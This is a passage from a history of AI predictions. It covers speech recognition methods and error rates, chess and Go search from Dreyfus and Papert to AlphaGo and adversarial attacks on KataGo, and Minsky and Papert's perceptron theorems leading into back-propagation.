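The total, about 0.156, is the probability of this sound if the word was "ice". If a speaker drags out the vowel, the model stays in the first state for longer. The program estimates the numbers from recordings, so nobody has to set them by hand. IBM's translation program later used much the same method to estimate which words correspond.

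To choose between words that sound alike, a program also needs information about which words go together. Dragon got this from its grammar, while IBM's speech group used probabilities it had estimated from English text. A table of such probabilities is a *language model* in the older, narrower sense. As in statistical translation, the program looks for the words *W* that make *P*(*W*) × *P*(*X* | *W*) largest, where *X* is the sound.

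Consider someone who says "an ice cube". Spoken at normal speed, it sounds almost exactly like "a nice cube". Suppose the sound even fits the wrong version slightly better, and that the language model works with pairs of words. With invented numbers:

| Candidate *W* | First word × second after first × third after second | *P*(*W*), in ten-billionths | *P*(*X* given *W*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
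| a nice cube | 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.00001 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| an ice cube | 0.004 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |

"An ice cube" wins by a factor of almost 70 because "cube" often follows "ice" and hardly ever follows "nice". If the last word had been "day", the same method would have chosen "a nice". The program makes the kind of guess that Pierce attributed to human listeners, but it uses only counts of which words follow which, with no facts about ice, such as that it is cold.

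Many experts doubted that this could work. Noam Chomsky had shown in the 1950s that no model with a fixed amount of memory can capture all of English grammar, because clauses can nest without limit. But as Huang and colleagues point out, one can use such a model to approximate English without believing that English works that way. Church adds that these models worked in practice because most of the useful clues in a sentence are close together, and attempts to handle the distant ones tended to break more sentences than they fixed.

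Dragon made mistakes in 51 percent of sentences over a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for the group's earlier program, Hearsay-I. Dragon ran five to ten times more slowly, but faster computers removed that drawback.

### Tests that everyone shared

The new methods also needed a way to find out whether a change had helped. Researchers settled on the *word error rate*, which is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

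where *S* is the number of words the program replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "put it in an ice bucket" and the program types "put in a nice bucket", it has left out one word and replaced two, so the rate is 3/6, or 50 percent.

The figure means little unless different programs transcribe the same recordings, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the microphone or the choice of words. Pierce had made this complaint about the statistics of the 1960s. In the late 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began yearly evaluations on common tests. *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems* (1989), by Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, credited much of the progress to how clearly the right answer was defined. Research on the meaning of sentences had no comparable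 measure and had advanced less. When programs did well on one test, the evaluators moved to a harder one, from sentences read aloud to news broadcasts and then telephone conversations.

The measure has an obvious weakness, because it counts mistaking "a" for "the" as much as dropping "not". Church thinks Pierce would have regarded such scores as a distraction from the scientific questions. A company also couldn't tell from them whether customers would pay.

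Researchers at Bell Labs were still making Pierce's argument twenty years after his letter. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) called transcription "arguably impossible to achieve" without some ability to understand the message. Makhoul and colleagues were more hopeful, expecting the error rate for large vocabularies to fall about fivefold within a decade. They estimated that the field might need hundreds of hours of recorded speech and billions of words of text. They were right that data mattered, but their estimate was much too low. By 2014, developers were using thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words.

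In 1997 Baker's company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program that took dictation at normal speaking speed on a home computer. By then such programs had vocabularies so large that users no longer noticed missing words. Even so, when Lippmann (1997) compared people with machines on the same recordings, the machines often made more than ten times as many errors.

### The plateau of the 2000s

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in a blog post, *Rest in Peas*, that accuracy on conversation had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80 percent, far below the 98 percent that people can reach, and that more data and faster computers no longer helped. The US government's standards institute had stopped testing conversational speech, and DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. The approach of the last two decades, he wrote, "has hit a dead end". He thought that computers would need artificial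 intelligence before they could understand speech, a view close to Pierce's.

*Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay poorly informed. It compared Fortner to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. The reply fairly defended the products people were using, but it didn't answer his claim that accuracy on conversation had stalled. A better objection is that part of his evidence was the end of the official tests, which couldn't measure progress once they had stopped.

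Fortner's description of the method was roughly right, but his forecast was out of date within about a year. Until then, programs had described the typical sounds of each hidden state with a mixture of bell curves. Researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a neural network of many layers, which estimates how likely each state is given a stretch of sound. In 2011 Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft reported that this cut the word error rate on a set of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. They kept the hidden Markov model and the language model, so only one component had been limiting the method, and nobody could have learned that from a flat line on a chart.

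Researchers had misjudged the pace too. Furui recalls that around 1990, after twenty years of work on speech, he was asked how long it would take to match human listeners. He asked for another twenty years. In 2015, about twenty-five years later, he wrote that useful systems were everywhere but still far from human performance. Two years after that, Microsoft measured a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone calls between strangers. According to Sonix, this matched professional transcribers on the same calls.

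### Was Pierce wrong?

Pierce had said that a general typewriter was impossible without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language. A single machine that managed without them would refute him, and Microsoft's 2017 system comes close. It could transcribe telephone conversations between strangers but couldn't have taken part in them. If "general" only means taking dictation on any subject from a cooperative speaker, the home computer programs of 1997 had already refuted him, with even less that anyone would call intelligence.

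Pierce never said how accurate the typewriter had to be. He could reply that a machine that fails at a noisy party is not general, but if the typewriter must match people in every setting, his claim becomes almost true by definition.

Every successful system used expectations about language as well as sound, just as Pierce said listeners do. These systems partly met his condition, since knowing which words go together is part of what a native speaker knows. But he was wrong to assume that this part would be useless without the rest. The newest systems are no longer a test of this, because developers now build large language models into speech recognisers, and those models have much of the knowledge he demanded.

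Pierce's economic doubts lasted longer. In 2007, Church wrote that a sceptic like Pierce would still find it hard to justify the field's spending, because it had not produced something that almost everyone used almost every day. Voice assistants arrived on smartphones a few years later.

### How well machines transcribe now

On Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognisers, the leader in mid-2025 was Nvidia's Canary-Qwen. It averaged 5.6 percent word errors over eight sets of English recordings. Set beside the earlier results, this looks like no progress at all:

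| Year | What the program had to recognise | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Ten digits, one speaker | 1–3% | Davis and colleagues |
| 1969 | 561 words and short sentences, one speaker | 8% | Vicens |
| 1976 | 1,011 words, restricted sentences | 3% | Reddy |
| 1989 | 1,000 words, continuous speech, looser grammar | 5–10% | Makhoul and colleagues |
| 2001 | Unrestricted conversation | about 20% | Fortner |
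| 2017 | Telephone calls between strangers | 5.1% | Sonix |
| 2025 | Eight kinds of English recording | 5.6% | Hugging Face |

The rates stay in the same range because the tests kept getting harder. Only the rows for 2001 and 2017 cover roughly the same task, and between them errors fell by about three quarters.

The average for 2025 also combines very different error rates. Canary-Qwen got 1.6 percent of the words wrong in clearly read audiobooks, but about 10 percent both in meetings and in business calls whose speakers have accents from around the world. The people in those meetings each wore a headset. A single microphone on the table makes transcription harder because it also picks up echoes and noise, and when two people talk at once, the program has to separate their voices before it can transcribe either.

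Accents and dialects also affect accuracy within one country. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' systems on interviews with Americans and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so unfamiliar grammar could not explain it. The training data probably included too few Black speakers, a problem that more varied recordings can reduce.

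Invented text is a newer problem. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a neural network trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It produces a transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains little information, as in a long pause, it may add plausible text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Almost two fifths of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent story. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses.

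An invented sentence in a transcript barely changes the word error rate. An hour of speech contains roughly 9,000 words, so ten invented words raise the rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, even if they name a drug in a recording of a doctor.

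## Why were chess and Go thought beyond computers?

Chess has none of the ambiguous words or noisy recordings that made translation and speech so hard for programs. Its rules are exact, and in principle a computer could find the best move by working through every possible continuation. In practice, this is prevented by *combinatorial explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer or larger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn. Counting each player's turn as one move, looking four moves ahead means examining 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 = 1,500,625 positions. Looking six moves ahead means examining nearly two billion, and a common estimate for the number of complete games is 10¹²⁰.

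Chess programs therefore look ahead a limited number of moves and score each position they reach, for example by counting the pieces. Then they work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. They can skip much of this work without changing which move they choose. Suppose a program playing White has found that move A keeps the pieces level whatever Black does. It then tries move B and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for Black. It can reject B without checking Black's other replies, because that reply already makes B worse than A.

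This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, always finds a move as good as the full search would. If the program tries the best moves first at every turn, it needs to score only 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 positions four moves ahead, instead of 1.5 million. No program achieves that order, since it would need the results of the search beforehand. Even at its best, pruning only lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, and the number of positions still grows exponentially with each further move.

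Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s also used rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, to drop moves that looked unpromising. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, a heuristic can throw away the best move.

### Dreyfus's three kinds of thinking

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then hired him to evaluate Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's AI work and published his report over their objections.

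In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. With two years of Simon's ten remaining, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess".

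Dreyfus blamed these failures on three forms of human thinking that he believed digital computers lack. The first, *fringe consciousness*, means taking account of things at the edge of attention without examining them one by one. He quoted a chess player who was thinking aloud and began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in". The player had apparently not checked every piece to find it, and Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move. The player then started "counting out", working through moves and replies as a program does.

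*Essence/accident discrimination* means recognizing which features of a problem matter. Newell and Simon's logic program could plan a proof only because they had sorted its twelve permitted steps into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that a program that sorted the steps itself would need another program to tell it what counts as essential, and so on without end.

His term *ambiguity tolerance* meant using an idea only as precisely as the situation requires. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether capturing it would expose a king to attack. Some of these things depend on which other pieces are in danger, so a complete definition would be circular.

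The argument about danger is weaker than it looks, because a program needs no definition of danger if it can play out the captures and check which pieces are left. Dreyfus partly conceded this when he wrote that his objection to chess programs was "only a practical objection", since a computer could in principle calculate the whole game. His case against chess programs therefore depended on how much a computer could ever search, which he did not estimate.

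### The four areas

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave each one a forecast.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | Prospects on a digital computer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associative: meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Good | Programs could already do this in 1965 |
| II. Non-formal: meaning depends on context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Neural networks translate documents and recognise objects in photographs |
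| III. Simple formal: exact rules, manageable calculation | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Good | A program won the world checkers title in 1994 |
| IV. Complex formal: exact rules, too many possibilities | Chess, Go, proofs in harder mathematics | "Only a small extent" | Machines beat leading players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and have proved long-open conjectures |

Of his four forecasts, only the two favourable ones came true. The table was much more accurate as a ranking of difficulty. Computers succeeded at checkers first, then chess, then Go, and finally professional-level translation.

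He also proposed that a person should focus on the interesting part of a position and let a machine work through the alternatives, and he expected such a pair to be "a formidable opponent". In the 2000s, teams of this kind did beat computers playing alone in tournaments that allowed any mix of people and computers.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. He protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

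Dreyfus was right about the wording. His loss also revealed little about strong chess, and nothing about whether a master has to zero in, because he was a weak player. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes him as "simply a beginner".

But Dreyfus had drawn a conclusion from his fact, writing that current difficulties suggested "that the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked whether Mac Hack, which played respectable tournament chess, was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus's method of locating the boundary had failed in the case he discussed most fully. Otherwise, "significant" meant something like beating the world champion, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary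 human competence were not deluding themselves.

### Papert's technical reply

Two of the objections in Papert's memo apply to many other claims about what computers can't do. The more important is that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm, or step-by-step method, as proof that the problem had no solution. For instance, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in an enormous list, as if it had to read every entry. People can find a number in a telephone directory without reading all of it because the names are in alphabetical order. Programmers could use the same ordering, and they had better methods too, such as calculating from the name itself where in memory to look.

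The other objection is that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from those of the first decade, without asking what a computer a thousand or a million times as powerful could do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no room for a number between "twenty" and "enormous". In chess, with 35 possible moves a turn, a machine a million times as fast searches only about four moves deeper by plain search, or nearly eight with ideal pruning. But each extra move of depth made chess programs noticeably stronger.

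Papert's figures also undermined the distinction Dreyfus had drawn between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took the average number of legal moves to be seven in checkers and 30 in chess, which makes the difference between the games one of degree. Even with seven legal moves per turn, there are about 80 million billion positions twenty moves ahead, and a computer examining a million a second would need some 2,500 years to search them. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, however, the same search takes less than ten minutes, so the 2,500 years applies only to an algorithm that examines every position.

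Papert also complained of a double standard. Dreyfus had argued that a program that ignores some moves will sometimes miss the winning one, so there will always be games people can win and machines can't. Papert objected that people miss winning moves too. He also thought some failures had ordinary causes. The early chess programs had played so few games that he was almost sure they were full of programming errors. He attributed the slow arrival of machines that read print, another of Dreyfus's examples, to cost, since such a machine had to be cheaper than a typist.

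Papert distinguished four barriers to progress: things no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. Only the first is a real limit. He thought the main obstacles to building a mildly intelligent robot were lack of money and people. He dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. That is a hostile description of neural networks, so although Papert was right about Dreyfus's reasoning, he rejected an early form of the method that later succeeded at Go.

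### Deep Blue and the wrong route to the right answer

John McCarthy expected computers to play master chess, but he too misjudged how they would do it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that master play would take "more than just improving the present methods of searching trees". A program would have to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas, such as how a rook and an advanced pawn can work together, and apply them to new positions. He had bet £250 that programs would do better than Lighthill's amateur by 1978. He lost that year when David Levy, the Scottish master on the other side of the bet, defeated the best program available.

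But McCarthy also observed in his review that when a program blundered, it had usually failed to examine a line of play and had seldom misjudged the final position. He concluded that programs should choose better which lines to examine. His observation did lead to success, but through the simpler remedy of examining every line. The leading program of the mid-1970s, from Northwestern University, looked at every legal move to a fixed depth, and this approach grew stronger every year as computers got faster.

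In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used 480 chips designed for chess and examined more than 100 million positions a second. It had some of the knowledge McCarthy wanted, since it scored positions on about 8,000 features and grandmasters had helped prepare its openings. But it won mainly by search, which Dreyfus thought would run into exponential growth and McCarthy thought could bring little further improvement.

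### Why Go took longer

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. An average turn offers about 250 moves, so four moves ahead there are almost four billion positions. Positions are also much harder to score than in chess. A chess program can estimate who is ahead fairly well by counting pieces, but in Go the number of stones is a poor guide, and whether a group of stones will survive may depend on a fight on the other side of the board.

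Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. That was a fair description of the programs at the time, but his forecast was off by at least eighty years. Hut was extrapolating from programs that used hand-written rules about shapes and territory. McCarthy had likewise thought that a Go program would need to split the board into separate problems.

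*Monte Carlo tree search*, which the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, removed the need for a scoring rule. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end, where the winner is easy to determine, and uses the share of wins as the score. It plays more of these trial games for moves that have done well so far, so it looks far ahead in promising lines and barely at all in others. In 2008 such a program beat a professional who had given it a head start of nine stones. By 2013 four stones were enough. Even Coulom guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional on equal terms might take another ten years.

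In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that its builders used fairly standard components. They trained one neural network on millions of positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against itself. They trained a second network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo search.

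Programs of this family typically choose which move to explore next by computing, for each move,

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

and taking the highest result. *Q* is the average estimated chance of winning after that move in the search so far, *P* is the probability that the network gives the move at first sight, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of trials for all moves together, and *c* is a constant that sets how much weight untested moves get. With invented numbers, *c* = 1 and *N* = 100:

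| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.42 |

The program explores B next because it has tested B less than A, even though A has done slightly better. It ignores C and most of the 250 moves, which avoids most of the combinatorial explosion. The search can still lead the program to choose a move that the network initially rated low. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

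AlphaZero (2017) used no human games. Its single network started from random settings and played against itself, using search to help choose moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves that the search had favored and the winner of each game. Because search found better moves than the network could alone, each round gave the network better moves to learn from. The same method worked for chess, where AlphaZero beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. McCarthy's chess patterns had proved valuable, although a machine had beaten the champion largely without them twenty years earlier.

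### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Lee Sedol won one game, and for some years it seemed that nobody would beat the best programs again. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. With less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to outplay any human. The attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

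The attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It won against KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not try to save until it was too late. People can learn the trick. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, includes 15 games that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, played against a leading program on a public Go server. He won 14 of them without a computer's help.

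KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that also targeted rings. One won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The researchers also trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker needed less than 5 percent of the defender's computing to win 81 percent of games when the defender examined only 512 positions a move. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

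Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only against its own style may never learn to judge shapes that neither side creates. Extra training helped, since their attackers won less often than the original had against the unrepaired program, but there was no complete repair by mid-2024, and the weakness may well persist. Anecdotal evidence comes from an August 2026 livestream in which the former world number one Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by playing like a fool, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report.

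KataGo is still hard to beat with ordinary good play. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) notes that he started with a two-stone handicap in his favor and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Observers had expected him to lose despite these advantages.

Dreyfus's claim that there will always be games people can win and machines can't has therefore held up in Go so far. Papert's reply that people also make mistakes doesn't fully answer it, because a novice can learn to defend against the ring in minutes, while KataGo kept losing to variants of it after extensive training. But this is a flaw in what particular networks have learned, and nobody has shown that every digital computer must share it.

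### Was Dreyfus right about rules?

Dreyfus later gave a narrower account of what he had opposed. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he described his work since 1965 as a series of attempts to justify his intuition that AI built from facts and rules would eventually fail. He conceded that nobody had proved such AI impossible. He welcomed the revival of neural networks because they don't depend on written rules.

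The history of Go supports this version of his argument. Decades of writing rules by hand produced programs that a keen beginner could soon beat, while the much stronger AlphaGo relied on learning. AlphaGo's design also resembles his account of expert play. In a 1965 table, he prescribed "global intuition and detailed counting out" for chess and Go. AlphaGo's networks supply something like the intuition by picking out a few promising moves without examining the rest, and its search does the counting.

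In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. AlphaGo ran on digital computers, which stored its connection strengths as numbers in ordinary memory and computed each step of its play with arithmetic. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine that handles only definite symbols can't deal with anything vague or uncertain. Papert had already answered that the letter *x* can be a definite symbol while leaving open which number it stands for. In the same way, a network can use exact numbers to represent a weak hunch that a move is good.

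The 1965 paper contains hints of the solution. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took this to require new hardware, although an ordinary computer can simulate such a machine. He also knew of a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated its own tests for recognising patterns. He admitted that the program had partly solved a problem other experts could barely imagine solving, but dismissed it as rigid enumeration. Three years earlier, Bar-Hillel had similarly dismissed learning machines for translation.

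## What did mathematics rule out for neural networks and search?

A year after Papert criticised Dreyfus's reasoning, he and Marvin Minsky published proofs of the limits of one class of neural network, and many readers thought the proofs applied to all neural networks. Soon afterwards in Britain, James Lighthill drew an almost equally broad conclusion about AI from the mathematics of combinatorial explosion.

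### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a learning machine called the perceptron. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the Mark I version took input from a 20-by-20 grid of points. The grid fed 512 intermediate units, each wired to at most 40 of the 400 points, and these units sent signals to eight output units. Training adjusted only the strengths of the connections from the intermediate units to the output units, shifting them a little whenever an answer was wrong.

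Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of those strengths gives the right answers, this procedure will eventually find one. Minsky, who had been at school with him in the Bronx, didn't believe it at first. The claim turned out to be a theorem, and Minsky began to look for tasks that no setting can perform.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest such task for a single unit is *exclusive-or*. The unit has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and must switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than its threshold *θ*, so each of the four cases puts a condition on the numbers:

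| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | The unit should be | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | *θ* ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | on | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | on | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | off | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is at least zero, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. That contradicts the last condition, so no values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *θ* satisfy all the conditions, and training cannot find any.

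Adding one hidden unit, *h*, solves the problem. It receives both inputs with strength 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit switches on if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* > 0.5. When one input is on, the sum is 1 and the output switches on. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

Perceptrons can compute exclusive-or, although people often retell this as a proof that they can't. Rosenblatt's machine had intermediate units of the same kind as the hidden unit here. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, classed exclusive-or as a task of *order* 2, meaning that a perceptron can do it if each of its intermediate units can take input from two points.

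### Parity and connectedness

The more serious results concern tasks whose order grows with the size of the picture. *Parity* means deciding whether the number of black points is odd, and exclusive-or is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point. Each of the Mark I's units was connected to at most 40 of the 400 points, so the machine could not have learned parity for the whole grid.

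A figure is *connected* if it is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that if there is a fixed limit on how many points each unit can look at, perceptrons cannot test for connectedness on grids of every size. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron would need units that each look at many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert gave a short proof that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each of its units sees only a small area. The proof uses a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected if you alter either end in a certain way, but not if you alter both. The perceptron reports a figure as connected when its weighted sum is above a threshold. The sum for the original figure must therefore be at or below the threshold, and altering either end alone must raise it above. No unit can see both ends, so altering both adds the two increases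 together. The sum is then higher still, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure is connected, which is the same contradiction that arises with exclusive-or.

These theorems depend on two restrictions. The machine has only one layer of adjustable connections, with no loops, and each intermediate unit receives input from only part of the picture. Bernard Widrow, who built neural networks at Stanford, told Olazaran that this definition was too narrow to matter for the more complicated networks his group was working on. But some restriction was necessary, because if an intermediate unit could compute anything from the whole picture, a single unit could compute the answer and there would be no limit to prove.

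Without the restriction on layers, the result no longer holds. A network with more layers can apply exclusive-or to pairs of points, then to pairs of the results, and so on. For the Mark I's grid, this takes 399 copies of the small network above, arranged in nine rounds, and no unit receives more than three signals.

Minsky and Papert also proved that perceptrons can do some tasks, such as telling whether a figure is convex (free of dents and holes), with units that each look at only three points. Each unit checks whether two points lie in the figure while the midpoint between them lies outside. But they warned that a perceptron might not be able to learn a task even if it could represent it. For some tasks, the connection strengths would have to be absurdly large, and the learning time would grow faster than exponentially with the number of points.

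The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, only one of them connected, and Block wrote that it was virtually impossible to tell which by eye. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight but a poor defence of it as a machine for practical work, since a person can count the dots or trace the line with a finger, and an ordinary computer program can do the same with very little memory.

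### A guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with several adjustable layers. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks. They presented this view as a conjecture, calling it an important research problem to examine, or reject, "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem.

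Their doubt was about learning. They knew that networks of threshold units could in principle compute anything, and they pointed out, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, that a universal computer could be built entirely from such units.

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was very wrong, but the two researchers called it a guess and asked others to test it. They behaved better than most of the people who later repeated it as a finding.

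### How the result spread

Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, found that neural network research was in trouble well before the book came out. Researchers knew that hidden units would help, but they had no good way to train them. By the mid-1960s a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to building a mobile robot using symbolic methods. By then Widrow was applying his learning units to antennas and telephone systems, with growing success. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but couldn't get money for a large one, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

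As a result, few people still had a reason to point out what the theorems didn't cover. Block did so in his review, writing that researchers on his side had seen the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as "the final structure". He argued that the abilities of more complicated perceptrons were still mostly unexplored, but he had no impressive results to show.

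Symbolic AI, meanwhile, was doing well and benefited from having no rival. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the lack of competing theories of intelligence as evidence for their own. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the belief that neural networks had to be abandoned grew out of symbolic AI's rise as an established field, with its own funding and authorities.

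Minsky and Papert knew how people had read their book. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted a single mechanism for all intelligence and therefore took the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". He also admitted to some hostility, because he had thought practical neural network projects were wasting money.

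Olazaran goes further, arguing that no part of Minsky and Papert's criticism was more rational than their opponents' defence. That can't be true of the theorems, which hold no matter who won the argument. It is closer to the truth about the guess. The main evidence for it was that researchers had tried for years to train networks with several layers and failed, which was a good reason to expect slow progress but a poor reason to abandon the approach.

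By 1983, the dismissal of neural networks had reached textbooks. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that the major AI textbooks of the period covered only symbolic methods. Elaine Rich's textbook of that year gave neural networks two sentences. She wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that the book would therefore not discuss them further. She based this decision on past failure and did not mention a theorem.

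### How back-propagation trains hidden units

When a network gives a wrong answer, the trainer knows what the output units should have done but not what the hidden units should have done. Threshold units make this worse. A small change in a connection usually has no effect until it reaches the point where the answer flips, so the trainer can't tell whether to strengthen or weaken the connection.

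*Back-propagation* avoids both problems. It replaces the sudden switch with a smooth curve, usually 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) in the early networks, where *s* is the unit's weighted sum. Every small change in a connection then changes the output slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the effect. The program works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, reusing the results for each layer in the one before it. This gives the effect of every connection at once, with little more computation than running the network a few times.

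Take an input *x*, a hidden unit with output *h*, and an output unit with output *y*, where the right answer is *t*. Let *w* be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden unit and *v* the strength from there to the output. If the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², then

∂*E*/∂*w* = (*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*) × *v* × *h*(1 − *h*) × *x*.

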